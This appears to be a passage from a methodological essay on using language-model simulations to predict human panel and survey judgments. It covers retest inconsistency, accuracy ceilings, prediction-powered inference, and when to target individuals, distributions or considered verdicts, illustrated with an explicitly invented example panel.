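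It is easier to make a simulator inconsistent than to make it inconsistent in the way people are. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) compared simulated and real answers to three American political surveys. Personas built from demographic facts, party and ideology followed the party line too closely, and their opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as real people's. Adding invented life stories, instructing the model to be less stereotypical and sampling more randomly all weakened these correlations, but mostly by making each persona answer more erratically.

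Their alternative gives each persona its own lasting level of interest in politics, set of values, and issues on which it is more liberal or conservative than others who share its general politics. Less engaged personas depart from their party more often. The method then exaggerates the model's preferences so that each persona answers consistently, turning a 60–40 split between two options into about 94–6. Finally, it adjusts the answers to match the overall results within each party.

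In one of the surveys, people answered the same questions twice, ten days apart, and switched sides in 8.1% of cases. With the model Qwen3.8-27B, the new personas switched in 7.4% of cases, compared with 14.9% to 18.1% for the other methods. Bang and colleagues also compared the methods at the same level of consistency, so that random answers could not mask excessive correlations. The new personas had the smallest error in the correlations between questions in all six combinations of model and survey. Replacing the political details with hobbies and daily routines removed the benefit on Qwen, so longer descriptions alone do not explain it.

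The settings did not carry over perfectly to another model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, where the new personas switched sides in only 0.4% of cases, far less often than people do. A team would have to recheck the settings for every model it uses.

These personas cannot stand in for particular panelists. The method draws their values and peculiarities at random, without using the answers of the person whose demographics they share. Bang and colleagues state that they aim to match groups, not individuals. A persona may waver as often as a real panelist but on different questions.

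### A filled-in report sheet

The sheet below is for an invented panel. Three hundred people judge 40 chatbot replies as acceptable or unacceptable, then judge them again two weeks later. The simulator predicts each person's verdicts from an interview with that person. For simplicity, 70% of panelists give the more common verdict on each reply in each round, and the simulator predicts that verdict equally often. The sheet also lists results separately for people with and without a university degree.

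| Measure | Everyone (300) | No degree (180) | Degree (120) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw accuracy, first round | 76% | 74% | 79% |
| Same predictions, second round | 75% | 73% | 78% |
| Baseline: most common answer | 70% | 69% | 71.5% |
| Baseline: demographic simulation | 71% | 70% | 72.5% |
| Retest agreement (95% interval) | 82% (81–83%) | 80% (79–81%) | 85% (84–86%) |
| Range for the accuracy ceiling | 82–90% | 80–89% | 85–92% |
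| Normalized accuracy | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Share of the gap closed, over most common answer | 50% | 45% | 56% |
| Cohen's kappa: simulator / retest | 0.43 / 0.57 | 0.39 / 0.53 | 0.48 / 0.63 |
| Brier skill: simulator / highest possible | 0.26 / 0.57 | 0.23 / 0.53 | 0.31 / 0.63 |

Normalized accuracy is the same for people with and without a degree, but the simulator misreports five more verdicts per hundred from those without one. Their lower consistency explains only part of this, since the simulator also closes less of their gap and gets a smaller share of the skill possible for them (43%, against 49% for people with a degree). For the panel as a whole, the simulator is six points short of retest agreement and between six and 14 points short of the ceiling. Its skill score is 0.26 out of a possible 0.57, so its forecasts still miss more than half of the predictable differences between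 panelists.

The intervals assume that retest agreement varies between people with a standard deviation of eight points, and they apply only to these 40 replies. If agreement varied as much between replies as between people, the interval for similar new replies would be about 79% to 85%. Differences between groups need intervals too. Even with 1,052 participants, Park and colleagues' interval for the best simulation's accuracy gap between political ideologies still ran from 3.6 to 6.2 points.

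## When to predict the person and when to predict the panel

Developers often need to know how many panelists accept a reply, not which ones. Inconsistency interferes much less with predicting that number, because slips towards "acceptable" on a given day partly cancel out slips the other way. The calculations below use the earlier probability model unless a source is named.

### Sixty in favor out of a hundred

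Suppose 60 of 100 panelists usually favor a reply and 40 usually oppose it. On retest, they reverse their verdicts 14% of the time, the rate for the sacrificial dilemmas. Assume that all panelists are equally inconsistent and that their errors are independent. If a recorded verdict differs from the panelist's usual one with probability e, two verdicts from the same person differ with probability 2e(1 − e). Setting this equal to 0.14 gives e ≈ 0.076.

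The expected number in favor is 60 × 0.924 + 40 × 0.076, or 58.5, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.076 × 0.924), or 2.6. Noise overturns the majority about once in a thousand times. A predictor given everyone's usual verdict would still get seven or eight of the 100 individual answers wrong, but its forecast of the total would typically be off by about two.

A close vote is less secure. If 52 panelists are usually in favor, the expected count is 51.7, and the actual count falls below half about one time in five.

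For n panelists and a retest disagreement of d, the standard deviation of the count is √(nd/2). This holds whether a few people waver a lot or many waver a little, so two rounds are enough to calculate it. The expected count is below 60 because supporters outnumber opponents, so more of them could slip. Adding panelists does not remove this shift towards half, but a developer who wants the number of usual supporters can correct for it: (0.585 − 0.076) / (1 − 2 × 0.076) = 0.60.

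The assumption of independent errors matters more. Suppose a news story turns 10 of the 60 supporters against the reply for a week. The expected count drops to 50, and the panel is as likely to show a majority against the reply as one for it. Recruiting more people would not help if they had all seen the same story. Even if shared influences were weak, so that any two panelists' errors correlated at only 0.05, the standard deviation of the count would rise from 2.6 to 6.5, and the majority of 60 would fall below half about one time in twelve.

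### How far real distributions moved

Park and colleagues used total variation distance to measure how much their participants' answer distributions changed between the two rounds of the GSS. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes it as the share of answers that would have to move to another option for the distributions to match. If 60% of a panel accepts a reply and a simulator predicts 52%, the distance is 0.08.

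| Compared with participants' first-round answers | Total variation distance |
|---|---|
| The same participants two weeks later | 0.020 |
| Public GSS of 2022 | 0.071 |
| Simulation from interview and survey answers | 0.106 |
| Simulation from interview | 0.125 |
| Simulation from demographic facts | 0.244 |
| Simulation from a short self-description | 0.271 |

(Averages over 132 questions. All simulations use Opus 5.5.)

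Participants changed about 21% of their answers to these questions, but the distributions moved by only 2%, so more than nine tenths of the changes canceled out. Independent noise alone would have moved the distribution by about 1.1% for a typical yes/no question and about 1.4% for a three-option question, so any shared shift during those two weeks was small.

The best prompted simulation was five times as far from the participants' first-round distributions as their own second round was. People's inconsistency may account for a simulator's errors in predicting individuals, but it does not account for errors in predicting the distribution.

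The 2022 survey matched the participants' overall distribution of answers more closely than any prompted simulation did, even though different people had taken it two years earlier. Reweighting it to match the participants' demographics did not help. When a public survey already includes a question, its results are therefore a better source for the overall distribution than a simulation, though they are of little use for predicting individuals. Few public surveys, however, include questions about particular chatbot replies.

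Sampling chance also limits how accurately a small panel's verdict can be predicted. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) compares the distance between simulated and human answers with the distance expected between two human samples drawn from the same distribution. OpenAI's study collected about 17 opinions per prompt. If 60% of the public accepts a reply, a perfect forecast of that figure would still differ from the share among 17 panelists by nine or ten percentage points on average.

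### Good individual guesses, bad totals

Suppose every panelist has a 60% chance of accepting a reply. A simulator that makes the best single guess for each panelist predicts "acceptable" every time. The simulated panel is therefore unanimous, while the real one splits about 60 to 40. A developer who wants the distribution should average the simulator's predicted probabilities instead of counting its most likely answers.

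Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, found a similar gap in practice. They had three models predict two vaccine attitudes of 340 GSS respondents from six demographic facts. On whether vaccines are safe, Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched individuals about as well as a standard statistical model did, as measured by a version of Cohen's kappa that gives credit for near misses. Yet it predicted that 34% of respondents would disagree, when only 4% did. GPT-5.4-mini predicted that everyone would agree, when only 70% did.

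Predicting individuals better did not reliably make the predicted distribution of answers more accurate. When Huang and Lee rewrote the prompt as a formal survey record, Claude's kappa rose by 0.046 on a question about confidence in federal oversight of vaccine safety, but its predicted distribution moved further from the real one, while the other two models' distributions moved closer. *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (2026) reports a related result for simulated discussions, where a model that better predicts how each agent will change its opinion does not necessarily predict the group's average better.

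### Can simulations reduce the number of people to ask?

A team could ask some people and simulate the rest. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, tested how many human answers this would save. They used prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that needs real answers from some people and predictions for both those people and many others. The method uses the real answers to find the predictions' average error, then removes it. This protects the estimate from bias even when the simulator is badly biased.

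The estimate becomes more precise only if the simulator can predict which people will answer above or below the average. If ρ is the correlation between predicted and real answers, the largest possible reduction in variance is ρ², which requires unlimited predictions. In an experiment, the correlation has to hold among people in the same condition. Predicting only that one condition produces higher answers than the other does not make the estimate more precise.

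Wang and colleagues reconstructed 12 two-condition comparisons from the Twin-2K-500 dataset. The median correlation between the twins' responses and people's was 0.028. In a framing test, the twins reproduced the average effect fairly well (0.94 standard deviations, against 0.76 for people), but the correlation was 0.003. The highest correlation, 0.260, came from a task in which the twins got the direction of the effect wrong. Even there, the twins could add at most the equivalent of 7% more participants.

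The researchers then considered a study that recruited only 90% of its planned participants and asked whether the twins could make up the lost precision, which would require a correlation of about 0.32. At the original sample sizes, the twins never did so in 500 repetitions of each comparison. In a smaller design, with 114 of 128 planned participants, they succeeded 17.8% of the time on the best task and at most 3% of the time on the others. Some of those successes must have been luck, because even the best task's correlation in the full data was too low.

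The twins' personality and ability scores may have had little to do with these tasks. Wang and colleagues therefore added a study of how American Democrats and Republicans misjudge each other's hostility, in which a person's party matters directly. Across six models, the average correlation was at most 0.22, and the variance fell by no more than 6.9%. GPT-5.4 was the most informative about individuals, while Qwen3.8-27B came closest to the average human results.

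Wang and colleagues note that noise in people's answers also limits how many human answers twins can save. A perfect predictor's correlation with people's answers is the square root of the answers' reliability, so for a simple average it could reduce the variance by a share equal to that reliability. Even with a reliability of 0.3, perfect twins could save 30% of the human answers. Inconsistency is therefore unlikely to be the main reason the real twins saved so little.

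The savings may be larger on ordinary opinion questions. The best prompted GSS simulation had a Brier skill score of 0.28, which for well-calibrated forecasts on yes/no questions implies a possible saving of roughly a quarter. But everyone in the simulated group must first have given a long interview and answered a survey, so this makes sense only for a panel that a company plans to use many times.

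Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) write in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that uncorrected simulations can help a team find flaws in a design or choose what to test next. For firm conclusions about people, they recommend correcting the simulations with human data, because simulations that succeed in one setting may still be systematically biased in another.

### A verdict from one named person

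The accuracy ceiling applies in full when a model answers on behalf of one person, because averaging across people cannot cancel out that person's errors. Examples include a model that represents someone in a discussion and a decision aid based on one doctor's judgments.

Boerstler and colleagues think a single session is enough when people are likely to have clear preferences, or when 80% to 90% stability is acceptable. For example, it might not matter much if someone wavers between a candy bar and a piece of fruit. They say researchers need to ask again when questions are hard and have serious consequences, such as who gets a kidney.

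A team can find each person's usual verdict with few questions by asking everyone twice and asking a third time only when the first two verdicts differ. With 14% disagreement, that takes an average of 2.14 questions per verdict. If everyone is equally noisy, taking the majority reduces the share of wrongly recorded verdicts from 7.6%, the rate from asking once, to 1.6%. This assumes that people do not remember their earlier answers and that each person has a usual verdict.

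A panelist who keeps switching her verdict on a case may be indifferent. Boerstler and colleagues point out that indifference can be a consistent way of deciding, but that the patients are not indifferent to the outcome. Recording her verdict as a probability close to 50% and settling the case by some other rule would be better than treating her latest answer as a firm preference. Dropping the verdict would hide that she found the case close. The team should leave out a verdict only when it has separate evidence of carelessness, such as a failed attention check.

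### The distribution of opinion

The main limits on predicting a panel's distribution of verdicts are the number of panelists and any influence they share. The team should keep everyone's first answer, including those from people who later changed their minds. Without them, it would be measuring only the opinions of people with firm views.

The distribution of answers also includes people without a view. In Huang and Lee's data, 26% of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed that vaccines are safe, but the three models predicted this answer for between 0% and 5% of them. Huang and Lee suggest that some of these respondents had no opinion and that the models inferred one from their demographics. A developer relying on such a simulation would overestimate how many people have taken a side.

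Retesting a sample of the panel is still useful because it shows whether the total has shifted. If the shift is larger than independent noise would explain, the team should look for a shared cause, such as a news event.

### A majority verdict

Whether one round is enough to establish the majority view of these 100 panelists depends on the margin. One round is plenty at 60 to 40, but at 52 to 48 the team needs more data and can either ask the same people again or recruit new ones.

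If the panel is supposed to represent the public, adding new people helps more than asking the same people again. In a nearly even vote with 14% retest disagreement, asking the same 100 people twice lowers the variance of the estimated share by about 14%, whereas adding 100 new people halves it. Asking again is better only when the goal is to learn the verdict of these particular people, as on a jury, or when new panelists cost far more than repeat questions.

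For one contested pair in the larger kidney study, participants chose patient A in 52.9% of all their answers. Boerstler and colleagues say participants' instability makes it difficult to be certain of that majority. With retest agreement of around 80%, this inconsistency would reverse the majority in about a quarter of single rounds. Over ten rounds, though, it contributes a standard deviation of only about 1.4 percentage points, while having 52 participants contributes about five. The doubt about what the wider public would choose therefore comes mostly from the small sample.

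When a vote stays close, the share in favor is more informative than the winning side. *STABLEVAL* (2026), which compares ways of combining human ratings of AI systems, finds that majority votes can be perfectly stable when raters mostly agree. Keeping the uncertainty in the ratings helps most when raters disagree.

### A search for dissenters

A developer may want to find the few people who object to a reply that most accept, perhaps because they know something the others do not. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) warns that a majority vote can silence people whose experience gives them an important perspective. To find the objectors, the developer needs correct verdicts from individuals, and noise does more damage here because objections are rare.

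Suppose 10 of 100 panelists usually object and each recorded verdict has a 7.6% chance of being wrong. The team will record about 16 objections, nearly seven of them from people who usually accept the reply. Asking only those 16 people again will remove nearly all the false objections. About nine people will object a second time, and eight or nine of these will be real dissenters. The team will miss one or two of the 10 real dissenters.

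The example probably overstates the problem for easy cases, because people in the kidney studies were almost perfectly consistent on cases where nearly everyone agreed. The nine repeated objections are also a poor estimate of how many people object, because the team didn't ask anyone who first accepted the reply to judge it again.

It would be a mistake to drop unstable objections without asking again, or to assume that unusual answers come from poor raters. *NUTMEG* (2025) presents a statistical model that separates systematic disagreement between groups from careless answers. In simulated data it recovered both the majority's and the minority's views, whereas traditional models can mistake a competent minority for low-quality raters. It overestimated disagreement when dissent was very rare, so a team would still need to ask the dissenters again.

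A simulator can help a team decide whom to ask. If it gives several panelists a 30% chance of objecting and everyone else 5%, its most likely answer is "acceptable" for every panelist, but its probabilities identify the people worth contacting first. The team should check that the simulator is accurate for the group most likely to object. In Huang and Lee's study, all three models' errors on vaccine safety were 1.4 to 2.7 times as large for Republicans as for Democrats.

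### First answers or considered ones

So far, the target has been the panelist's ordinary answer. A developer could instead ask her to think the question over and hear the arguments before she decides, and make that verdict the target.

The case for using considered verdicts is that a quick answer may be a poor guide to what someone values. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form preferences partly through interaction, so a snapshot can misrepresent their longer-term commitments. *Justice After Identity* (2026) treats preferences as evidence about how AI should behave, but not as the final standard. It points to the philosopher John Rawls's idea of reflective equilibrium, in which people revise their principles and their judgments about particular cases until the two fit together. Considered verdicts might also be steadier. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic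 Alignment* (2025) cites consumer research in which prompting people to reflect on trade-offs made their stated preferences more stable.

Huang and Lee, by contrast, defend the recorded answer as a meaningful target even when the attitude behind it is neither fixed nor consistent. The person chose that answer when asked, and nobody had to decide which arguments she should hear beforehand. The choice of arguments can steer the result, especially if a language model leads the reflection. A panel that has spent an evening on a question also no longer represents the public, because most people have not done the same.

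More thought doesn't always make answers steadier. Keswani and colleagues found that participants who took longer over the kidney choices were slightly less consistent, though the difficulty of the choices may explain both the extra time and the inconsistency. They leave open whether an AI system should follow a person's earlier preference, the later one or neither, since this depends on why the preference changed. Giving recent choices more weight makes sense if the person has learned something, but not if they were tired when they made those choices.

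The choice between predicting first answers and considered verdicts should depend on the purpose of the prediction. A developer who wants to know how users will react to a reply needs first answers, because most users will not deliberate before reacting. A developer writing a rule for millions of conversations has better reason to prefer considered verdicts, provided that panelists can see and challenge the material they receive. Considered verdicts need their own retest, because retesting quick answers does not show how consistent people are after reflection. The team could randomly assign half the panel to reflect, then ask both halves again two weeks later.
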